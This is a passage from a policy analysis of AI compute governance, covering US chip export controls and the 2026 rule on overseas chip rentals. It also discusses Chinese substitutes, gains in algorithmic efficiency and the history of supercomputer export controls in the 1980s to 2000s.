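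China might retaliate, for example by restricting its own exports or shutting out American companies, but the H20 episode suggests that this is a weak reason to keep allowing overseas rentals. China restricted imports of that chip in 2025 after the United States had loosened its own rule, so its restrictions don't depend only on how strict American rules are. Friendly governments may have more reason to be annoyed, because BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip licences. That could turn a dispute with one data centre into a dispute with a whole country.

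The objection that controls will push Chinese developers towards Chinese suppliers is stronger. A company with access to B200s has little commercial reason to use a slower domestic chip until it loses that access. Egan and Heim advised against barring all Chinese cloud customers partly for this reason. Supporters of the controls can answer that the Chinese government wants its own chip industry in any case, and that factories can't meet extra demand for chips they aren't yet able to make. This limits the shift in the short run, but extra orders help pay for new factories.

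According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, legislation on remote access would hinder foreign adversaries but also limit AI development in the United States. The limit on US development would most plausibly come from lost customers, since Chinese companies' rent helps pay for data centres. The November rule should do less of this harm than a broader law because it doesn't restrict rentals inside the United States.

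### The Remote Access Security Act and BIS's authority

That gap exists because BIS requires a licence for the chip rather than regulating the rental service directly, and treats a change in the chip's use as a transfer within a foreign country. A chip in a Texas data centre has never left the United States, so there is no export or foreign transfer to license. The National Law Review observes that the text of the rule still allows a Chinese company to rent compute there.

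The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology understands it to cover chips in the United States too. The Senate has its own version but hasn't passed it, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

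BIS's earlier support for the bill casts some doubt on its claim that it could act without one, though an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 are stronger evidence against the claim, because in them BIS itself concluded that selling computing capacity wasn't covered. BIS can reply that it would still be regulating only the hardware, not the service. A court might accept that argument for new shipments but reject it for chips that have been in the same data centre for two years.

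Support within the government also seems uncertain. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

The legal doubt may matter less to data centres than to lawyers, because an operator that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips can't risk losing its supplier while a case goes through the courts. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has much less to fear from a ban on future deliveries, and American police can't shut down its servers abroad.

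### First reactions and where demand may go

Malaysia has promised to cooperate. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a strong reason to keep its supply of American chips. But on the same day his ministry was still asking Washington what the rule required, and it planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

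Malaysia also plans to make data centres declare chips that fall under US export controls, and its ministry intends to collect customer information as part of this. But the government does not expect to bring its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027, and the 90-day US deadline for existing providers falls in mid-February. Malaysian officials may therefore have little independent information when that deadline passes.

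Investment in Malaysian data centres may fall before their customers leave. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks of these data centres, and that projects which depend on Chinese demand may be in trouble. In CIMB Bank's worst case, six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of current construction would lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. These are early forecasts of the cost to Malaysia, and they don't measure how much compute China would lose.

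The years before November 2026 are good evidence that large developers will use a channel that a rule leaves open, especially when it is legal and offers better chips than smugglers can reliably supply. An approved list would have the same weakness if it covered only sales, or if it covered cloud providers at home but not abroad. The November rule wouldn't stop an American start-up that the US government had left off such a list from renting chips abroad, because BIS defines the excluded customers by their ties to China and other embargoed countries.

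Nobody can yet know where the Chinese demand will go. Some providers may get licences. Some customers may split their work into smaller rentals, move it to data centres in the United States, or use front companies whose owners are hard to trace. Chinese companies may also buy more H200s, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on some chip exports to China in January. An H200 has less than half the processing performance of a B200, so a company that replaced rented B200s one for one with H200s would lose more than half of that computing power.

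The number of licence applications by mid-February could provide the first real data, but it will not include operators that quietly dropped or kept their Chinese customers.

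## Other chips, smaller sites and more efficient training as substitutes

A developer who is refused controlled chips may be able to get the same result without them. This is substitution, a form of displacement that breaks no rule. A Chinese company that rented B200s in Japan was still using the chips that the United States wanted to keep from China, unlike one that buys chips from Huawei or trains the same model with a tenth of the compute.

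Better policing makes smuggling more expensive, but it doesn't affect substitution, which is legal. In the price model above, the cost of the substitute replaces the smuggler's price. That cost depends on how much worse the substitute is, and engineers tend to reduce it over time.

### Chinese AI chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei's best model, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's total 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

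That is very little for a country that wants to compete with the United States, but plenty for one refused developer, since it is 44 times the 20,000 H100s that the new company in the earlier example wants to rent. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia already has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At top speed, the data centre would perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. It also uses more electricity, at roughly 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent compared with about 1.25 for the Amazon cluster described earlier.

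Assuming top speed is especially generous to Huawei's chips, because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. However, the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan is right, large-scale training on Chinese chips is already possible, but the claim seems to be unverified.

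Chinese chips are a much better substitute for running models than for training them. A chip running a large model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so its memory speed can matter more than its arithmetic speed. The faster-memory version of Huawei's Ascend 950 roughly matches the memory speed of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At that price, the two offer equal memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

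What limits Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the logic die. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, could supply far more logic dies than Huawei now uses, judging by the capacity estimates in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 divides Huawei's chips by the memory they use:

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
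|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory stockpiled before US controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory made in China | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that suppliers may no longer freely sell to China. Huawei also got roughly $500 million in logic wafers from TSMC through a shell company. So some of what looks like lawful substitution is diversion of parts rather than finished chips. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the smuggled share highly speculative, so it could be far off.

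Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's expected output that year. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### How much of the shift the controls caused

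Before the controls, Nvidia had 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that TrendForce projected Chinese suppliers would take about half of the country's high-end market in 2026, five times the 10% that Nvidia did not have. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of computing power and the second is a share of a market, but the change is too large for that difference to explain.

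The Chinese government has also kept Nvidia's chips out, so US controls are only part of the explanation. In July 2026, after the US government had decided to allow H200 exports, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why. The first deliveries followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Beijing had in effect set up its own approved list to protect domestic chipmakers.

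By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is nearly as much compute as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had since stopped shipping licensed H200s to China.

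China wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) describe the H200 purchases as temporary relief for training while self-sufficiency remains the aim. But Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips almost exclusively for as long as they could. The US controls probably led them to order Chinese chips instead, and they gave Beijing a good reason to distrust American supply. By 2026, Chinese policy was the main obstacle to H200 sales in China, while US rules still kept out Nvidia's newer chips. Nobody can fully separate the effects of the two countries' policies, because China's is partly a response to the American one.

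Chinese buyers value Nvidia's chips above domestic ones. By the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a single source cited by CNA. An ordinary server with eight H100s costs about $276,000 at the prices given earlier. Few companies would pay such a premium if Huawei's chips worked nearly as well, though a worldwide memory shortage may explain some of the increase.

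The US controls raised demand for Chinese chips, but they also held Huawei back and reduced supply by denying China advanced lithography machines and foreign memory. An approved list that only restricted whom suppliers could sell to would raise demand without reducing supply. If it covered a large market for many years, the extra demand could also make the rival chips better. Epoch AI describes how this might happen: as Chinese developers do more work on Huawei's chips, they find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more useful to everyone else.

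For a purely domestic list, this danger looks small at present. An American start-up that the government left off the list would struggle to buy from Huawei. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company can't yet meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The start-up's other options for a large training run are mostly American chips, which the list would cover.

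### Staying below the threshold

Buyers can respond to a limit on the power of each chip by ordering many weaker ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US export rules, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. Their combined list price is over $35 billion. If the limit of 2,400 TPP for less dense chips applies to these cards, each has at most 15% of an H100's processing performance, and three million of them are equivalent to at most about 450,000 H100s, half of Huawei's output for 2026. At list price, each H100-equivalent would cost $77,000 or more, three times the price of an H100, and making so many small processors work together takes extra work. The three companies have only placed orders, and Beijing could hold these cards up too.

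A limit on the size of each site raises a similar problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) modelled training split among small unregistered sites and found it feasible at a higher cost. Rahman thinks that combining registration with chip tracking and inspections would make this much harder to hide.

The wording of the rule determines whether splitting a job across many small sites is a substitute or a violation. If the rule applies to each site separately, the developer has complied. If it counts sites working on the same job together, as the US rule of November 2026 does for linked data centres, the developer has broken it and investigators have a violation to look for.

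### Doing the same with less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with fewer operations, for instance by improving the model's design or choosing better training data. Suppose that these algorithmic gains cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of three every year. A capability that takes a run of 10^26 operations today then takes:

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations in two years

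A few weeks later, training the model takes less than 10^25 floating-point operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act now presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the registration threshold were 10^25, a developer who can't register could train that model without permission about two years from now. The limits on computer performance in the 1990s failed for the same reason, though the improvement then came from hardware.

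A threefold yearly gain is close to the usual estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with an interval from 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, guessed at a fourfold yearly gain in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). The table shows how long each rate takes to bring the compute a capability needs below a threshold set at a tenth or a hundredth of today's requirement.

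| Yearly gain | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (halving every 14 months) | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 2.8 (every 8 months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 4 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 5.3 (every 5 months) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with the original GPT-4 gives a figure in the middle of this range. DeepSeek reported using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train V3, which was released in December 2024 and did at least as well as GPT-4 on most common tests. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, had used about six times as many operations, so training efficiency improved nearly threefold per year. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and developers of a later model can also draw on published work about an earlier one and sometimes train on its outputs.

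Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) uses DeepSeek to argue that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt to a shortage of hardware. A fixed limit does become less effective over time, but the paper concedes that the controls restrict Chinese companies' compute, and DeepSeek would presumably have made even better models with more of it.

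A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model use more compute on each problem. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of DeepSeek's V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text, though they add that this works only within limits. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the main legal thresholds count the operations used in training, not the computation used to run models. A registration requirement for rented compute covers more of this use if the provider counts every chip-hour billed. It would catch someone who runs a model on an enormous scale, but not someone who needs only a few hard problems solved.

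Downloading a model that someone else has trained and published is the cheapest substitute for a large training run. Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year in 2024, and by around three months on average in 2025. Test scores probably overstate the open models' abilities a little, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. Even a lag of a year is shorter than most of the waits in the table, so for many refused users the delay depends on when a developer with ample computing power decides to publish.

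A regulator could keep a fixed capability under control by dividing the threshold by three every year. The threshold would then fall from 10^26 to 10^24 in a little over four years, and more and more ordinary developers would have to register. Belfield's plan instead raises the threshold, to keep the number of regulated companies small. Both policies are coherent, but a single threshold cannot both track a fixed capability and cover only the leading developers.

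### How long the delay lasts

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), explain why monitoring the developers with the most compute may still be worthwhile as training becomes more efficient. Greater efficiency lets more people reach a given capability (the access effect) and lets everyone get more out of the compute they have (the performance effect). The developers with the most compute benefit from the second effect too, so they will usually reach each new capability first. If they are registered, a government can learn what a dangerous capability looks like before unregistered developers have it, which gives it some time to prepare.

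Their argument holds only if the best-supplied developers are the registered ones and the gains spread. If an excluded developer keeps a large discovery to itself, it could overtake a competitor with several times its compute. The argument also gives little indication of how useful the warning is. It may be very useful against cyberattacks, since defenders with newer models can look for weaknesses before attackers with older ones find them. It is less useful where a fixed level of ability is enough to do serious damage and defences take many years to build, as might be true of help with biological weapons.

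A training threshold doesn't delay access to a capability that today's open-weight models already have. For a new capability that needs ten times the threshold, the efficiency estimates suggest a delay of roughly one and a half to four years if nobody publishes a comparable model. If somebody does, the delay shrinks to between a few months and a year. The delay should last longest for uses that need a great deal of compute every day, such as running many thousands of AI agents at once, because downloading a model doesn't provide the chips to run it.

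## Supercomputer export controls from the 1980s to the early 2000s

From the 1980s, the United States tried to keep computing power from certain buyers by requiring a licence for many foreign purchases of supercomputers. Some buyers could get a machine only if they accepted rules about who used it and for what. These controls are the closest precedent for an approved list of AI developers, and they lasted long enough to show how such a system holds up over time. But they applied to exports, so they provide little evidence of how refused buyers inside the United States would behave.

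Regulators rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An important limit in the late 1990s was 7,000 MTOPS, or 7 billion operations a second. An H100's top speed is about 140,000 times as high, although the two ratings count different kinds of operation.

### Security safeguard plans

The strictest condition on a sale was the security safeguard plan, a set of promises about how the buyer would run the computer. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues describe a version from the early 1990s that covered machines of 195 MTOPS or more. It kept people of certain nationalities away from the computer, banned connections to networks or remote terminals, and required staff to read the usage logs every day.

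The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the full text of a standard plan from after April 2006, which is a little looser. Under that version, a sale to a country of concern works roughly like this:

1. The exporter applies for a licence. After several agencies have reviewed the application, BIS tells the exporter which safeguards it wants, and the buyer signs a plan that contains them.
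2. The buyer promises to use the computer only for activities that BIS has approved, and never for nuclear explosives, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that could carry them.
3. The buyer may not resell or move the computer without written permission. It also needs permission to upgrade the machine or combine it with others to make it faster.
4. The buyer keeps the computer in a secure building and runs software that admits only authorised people, limits their usage and logs what they do.
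5. Security staff monitor the system round the clock. They decide who may have an account, change passwords at unpredictable intervals and inspect programs where necessary. They remove any program that breaks the licence conditions, and they keep the logs for at least two years.
6. Nobody may run programs from elsewhere unless BIS has agreed. If it has, the buyer's certificate covers the remote users too, and the buyer keeps a record of what they all do.
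7. US officials may inspect the programs, logs and list of users at short notice.

Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate, and BIS kept the heavier conditions for riskier customers or faster machines.

Under the plan, people have remote access if they can create, load or run a program, but not if they only look up stored data or send transactions to an approved program, as a bank's customers do. A rule for AI could distinguish in the same way between a developer who trains a model on rented chips and a member of the public who asks a finished model a question.

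The plan's weakness is that the buyer polices itself. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the US government made little effort to check compliance. Commerce Department officials said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did so. They had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and regarded all such checks as the exporter's responsibility. But an exporter that hopes to sell more computers to the same customer has a conflict of interest when inspecting it.

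Safeguard plans also did not cover foreigners who used supercomputers in the United States. In the 1980s, US officials debated whether to bar Soviet-bloc nationals from machines at American universities and private companies. A visiting scientist could run a program there and take the results home without the computer leaving the country, much as Chinese companies later did with rented AI chips. A ban would have required each university to check its users' nationality.

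The problem persisted into the late 1990s, when a House select committee investigating transfers of American technology to China found that even the US nuclear weapons laboratories let foreign nationals use their supercomputers without the licences that export rules required. Many of the laboratories had trouble calculating their own machines' speed in MTOPS, so they could hardly have known when they needed a licence.

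### India's Cray and India's own computers

India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP/24, one of the leading American supercomputers of the 1980s, but the United States refused. In 1987 it sold India a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting instead, with safeguards on its use. Other Indian engineers reportedly wanted time on the machine and couldn't get it.

India also began to build parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. The best known was Param, from a government centre in Pune. Goodman and colleagues note that the early version used transputers, British microprocessors designed to work in groups. The manufacturer had sold more than a million transputers, its main distributor had an office in India, and connecting several hundred of them was straightforward. GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), gives US officials' estimate of about 2,000 MTOPS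 for later Param models, which used American processors. India had not let the officials test the machines.

The American refusal may have encouraged India's supercomputer programme, but India might have started one anyway. The timing fits, and the safeguards on the weather computer gave engineers outside the weather service a reason to want their own machine. But many other countries were building parallel computers by then. Intel introduced its first in 1985, and Soviet designers had worked on them for years. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a 1997 Senate hearing that India, Russia and China were only showing that they could do what everyone else could, which was to string small computers together (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls*, 1997). Reinsch was defending President Clinton's decision to loosen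 the controls, but the spread of cheap processors supports his point.

The refusal probably led India to start building parallel computers earlier, and to spend more public money on them, than it otherwise would have. Transputers made the project possible, and India would probably have built such machines eventually even if it had got the Cray it wanted.

Param was a limited substitute and slow to arrive. A decade after the Cray sale, GAO found that India still made few supercomputers, and that they were less powerful and of lower quality than American, Japanese and European ones. India therefore replaced some of the computing power it could not buy, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

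### The four tiers of 1996

In January 1996, the Clinton administration relaxed the controls and sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Countries | When a licence was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Russia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and those linked to weapons of mass destruction; above 7,000 for everyone else |
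| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Practically always, with refusal the normal answer |

Exporters selling computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries needed a licence for some buyers but not others, and they had to decide which buyers required one. The government had previously screened these customers.

The Commerce Department issued 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Over the same period, exports of high-performance computers rose about elevenfold, to 3,330 machines. Nearly 96% of the machines exported in the first two years of the new system needed no licence.

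These figures show how far government checks had fallen, but not how many computers reached people who should not have had them. The old system had rarely refused anyone outright. In fiscal 1995, the department denied one application out of 459, and 63 were withdrawn. Exports to tier 3 rose about sevenfold between 1995 and 1997, but exports to tier 1 rose tenfold, so the figures do not show that controls had been holding back many buyers in countries of concern. Much of the growth in both tiers probably came from ordinary business machines that had become fast enough to count as high-performance computers.

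When screening buyers, the companies often couldn't tell a civilian customer in China from a military one, because the necessary information was sometimes available only to the government, which was reluctant to share it. Diamond reports in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that the Commerce Department had publicly named only two organisations of concern before June 1997, one in Israel and one in India. It added 13 names that month. Reinsch said that publishing more could reveal intelligence sources, though he also maintained that companies had little difficulty recognising military customers.

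A closed approved list would largely avoid this problem, because a government can leave a buyer off the list without revealing what it knows. The list would not help with resellers, who were also a problem in the 1990s. One computer maker told GAO that its foreign customers resold machines to end users it didn't know. Another gave the end use of several computers as "resale".

### Sales to Russian laboratories and China

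In early 1997, Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy announced that it had acquired five American supercomputers, four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM. It wanted them to help maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. According to Diamond, the laboratories had obtained the machines by pretending they were for modelling soil and water pollution. The computers ran at 4,400 and 10,000 MTOPS, while a desktop computer of the time managed about 200.

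A seller who believed the pollution story could have thought that a 4,400-MTOPS machine needed no licence. But a 10,000-MTOPS machine needed a licence for any Russian buyer, so believing the story would not excuse selling one without it.

GAO later reported that 17 computers had gone illegally to Arzamas-16, a Russian weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Ivan Sofronov, one of Goodman's co-authors, had been head of computational mathematics at the laboratory. Their paper had proposed that Russian users should earn access to better computers by following the rules on lesser ones.

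Congress took up the issue after the Russian ministry announced its purchases. A laboratory that did not disclose its purchases might have escaped notice, so the true number of cases may be higher than the known number.

Exports to China often raised the question of who would use a computer after an apparently civilian buyer received it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences bought a Silicon Graphics machine and, according to Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the 1997 hearing, offered its power to "all the major scientific and technological institutes across China". Some of the academy's work was military. The academy was in effect running a small cloud service, so verifying the academy's identity could not establish who would use the machine.

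The Justice Department was also investigating a computer from Sun Microsystems that had reached China through Hong Kong. A reseller had sold it to a scientific institute in December 1996, but the buyer changed before delivery. The machine went to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", which China's trade ministry later said did not exist. The ministry identified the real buyer as a company with military ties. Sun got the computer back in November 1997, a rare outcome for diverted hardware.

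The House select committee found that China might have received up to 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. It judged that China was using such machines for nuclear weapons work, but acknowledged that little information was available on how China used them. The figure therefore shows a large opportunity for misuse, but not how often misuse happened.

### Sales that officials blocked

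Congress responded with a law that moved some of the screening from exporters back to the government. From February 1998, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before it sold a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) tracked 938 such notifications up to March 1999. Officials let 828 sales go ahead without a licence and objected to 101, which then needed one. The other nine notifications were incomplete. Of the 101 licence applications, the department approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which also blocked the sale. In total, 85 sales, or 9% of those notified, were blocked, although some customers had cancelled their orders.

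Nine of the objections concerned customers who had already received such a computer without a licence. The exporters had presumably judged these customers to be civilian, but officials with access to intelligence were less sure. Government screening therefore seems to have caught some buyers whom the companies had missed.

The 85 blocked sales are the closest this episode comes to a measurable group of refused buyers. In some cases, displacement occurred within the rules and through the same supplier, when the exporter cancelled its application and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. A customer that wanted 5,000 MTOPS and settled for 1,900 would have lost 62% of the performance, unless it bought three of the smaller machines and linked them.

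Nobody knows how common it was. The Commerce Department had no system for tracking whether exporters resubmitted returned applications, so it relied on its licensing officers' memory. A few phone calls to exporters could have produced a rough displacement rate for the late 1990s.

### What inspections could find

The same law required the department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country. Exporters shipped 390 in the first year. By the time the department reported to Congress, it had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%. All were favourable, meaning that an inspector had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the sale. In checks still under way, inspectors found that a distributor seemed to have sold two computers to a military user.

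The perfect record may partly result from how checks are counted. A suspicious machine leads to an investigation, and while the check stays open, it isn't counted as completed.

If the 104 machines had been a random sample, the result would still have been reassuring. With 3% of all machines diverted, the chance of finding 104 in a row where they belonged would be:

0.97^104 ≈ 4%

The true share of diverted machines would then probably have been below 3%, or about 12 of the 390.

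But the machines checked were far from a random sample. Of the 286 without a completed check, 187 were in China, which had allowed no inspections before June 1998. China agreed to limited checks that month, but according to the House select committee, it regarded American requests as non-binding, insisted that one of its own ministries carry out the checks, and allowed none after a computer had been in the country for six months. The committee called the terms wholly inadequate. Without assumptions about the unchecked machines, the number of them diverted could have been anything from none to 286.

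A favourable check also shows only where a computer is. GAO reported that the inspectors had no special training in computers and that officials at the US nuclear laboratories said a computer's real use is easy to hide. An expert could examine the computer's data, but this would be expensive and intrusive. A research institute that ran weapons programs at night on a properly delivered computer would probably pass the check.

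Even 390 visits that found no violations would not have established what share of refused customers went elsewhere, because inspectors visit only customers who received a computer.

### Why the limits kept rising

In 1992, the United States treated a computer rated at 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By 1997, according to Reinsch, Americans could buy a faster one in a shop for less than $2,000. The government had to either license office computers or raise its limits, and it raised them repeatedly. The table shows the limit above which a civilian buyer in China needed a licence.

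| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| April 1994 | 1,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |

The limit rose 28-fold in a little over six years, which means that it doubled about every 16 months.

Buyers could also make a computer faster after delivery, because many models had room for extra processors that a customer could add without telling the manufacturer. GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had broken the rules this way, and they provided no evidence that one had. The lack of evidence may mean that it didn't happen, or only that nobody inspected the machines.

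The main justification for the 1996 limits was a Stanford University study led by Goodman. It concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. One reason was the second-hand market. First owners begin to replace a model about two years after it goes on sale, and the manufacturer loses track of the old machines. The same should happen to AI chips as their first owners move to newer ones.

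GAO objected that the study gave no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not estimate the cost of controlling them. GAO also found that foreign competition had little effect. American companies dominated the market, Japan had coordinated its controls with the United States since 1984, and American exporters reported losing no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign rivals. On this evidence, the government could have kept stricter limits for longer.

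Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) was much more pessimistic. It called the system ineffective because buyers could link ordinary computers that needed no licence into a more powerful cluster. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for countries such as China. Indian research centres, including one on the US government's Entity List, were also building clusters.

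GAO's two positions are compatible. In 1998 it examined whether a refused customer could buy a comparable machine from another country, and found that this was mostly not possible. In 2000 it examined what the customer could assemble from parts, so foreign competitors no longer mattered. The Indian and Chinese supercomputers of the time were based on American technology.

Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a single supercomputer. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, had estimated in 1995 that linked machines totalling 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS could do the work of a single 20,000-MTOPS computer on certain problems, after six months to a year of effort. A buyer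 who was refused a supercomputer therefore had to acquire two to four times the nominal computing power and wait, which would deter a casual user but would be unlikely to deter a nuclear weapons programme.

The limits rose partly for reasons other than advances in technology. GAO found that the government had based a further increase on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. Only one of ten manufacturers had such a server, according to IT World Canada, and GAO called the decision "analytically weak". Computer companies wanted to export, and the government seems to have raised this limit before the market made it necessary.

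### AI chips compared with supercomputers

Goodman and colleagues used the number of units sold as a simple test of whether a government can control a computer. They advised governments to reduce controls significantly on any product that had sold 100,000 units, unless there were compelling reasons not to. In the early 1990s, Cray had just over 300 of its main machines in the field, each from a single source and difficult to install, so keeping track of them was fairly easy. Annual sales of workstations, the powerful desktop computers used by engineers, were about 500,000.

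AI chips already fail this test, since the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and a cluster that size is expensive and hard to hide, so it is more like a Cray than a workstation. The test therefore supports a registration requirement for large clusters and counts against one that covers every chip.

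Ordinary computers are also a weaker substitute than they were in the 1990s. At that time, supercomputers were beginning to use the same processors as personal computers, so millions of consumers paid for the progress that made the limits obsolete. The best AI chips depend on stacked memory and fast connections that home computers lack. The gap could still narrow, and the Chinese orders for millions of weaker graphics cards suggest that large companies are willing to try substitutes.

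How long a fixed limit remains effective depends on what it is meant to prevent. According to a Department of Energy study cited by GAO, a new nuclear state would need only personal computers for the simple weapons it could build, so no later limit on supercomputers could have stopped it. Similarly, a limit on AI computing power stops blocking a capability that needs a fixed amount of computation once ordinary hardware can supply that amount, and better training methods make this happen sooner. A limit can keep constraining companies that compete to build the best model for as long as chips remain scarce, because each company needs more compute whenever its rivals get more.

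Today's rules handle clusters better. The old limits applied to each machine separately, while the US rule of November 2026 counts all the chips in a data centre and in others linked to it. This helps only if the individual chips are also controlled. In the 1990s, the government could not have counted the parts of an Indian cluster, because anyone could buy them without a licence.

Under a safeguard plan, the buyer kept the records and watched its own staff, and the US government seldom looked at the logs. The greatest improvement with rented compute is that the cloud provider keeps the records. The provider can also cut off the customer's access. These advantages disappear when a developer owns its chips, as the largest technology companies do.

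Restricting a computer to an approved purpose would probably be harder now. Goodman and colleagues reported that telling applications apart as they ran had long been a problem, even on supercomputers under American control. A weather service at least runs much the same programs every day, so an unfamiliar program stands out. AI developers change their code constantly, and the code that trains a harmless model may be almost identical to the code that trains a dangerous one.

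## Drug precursors, firearms and radioactive material sold to registered buyers

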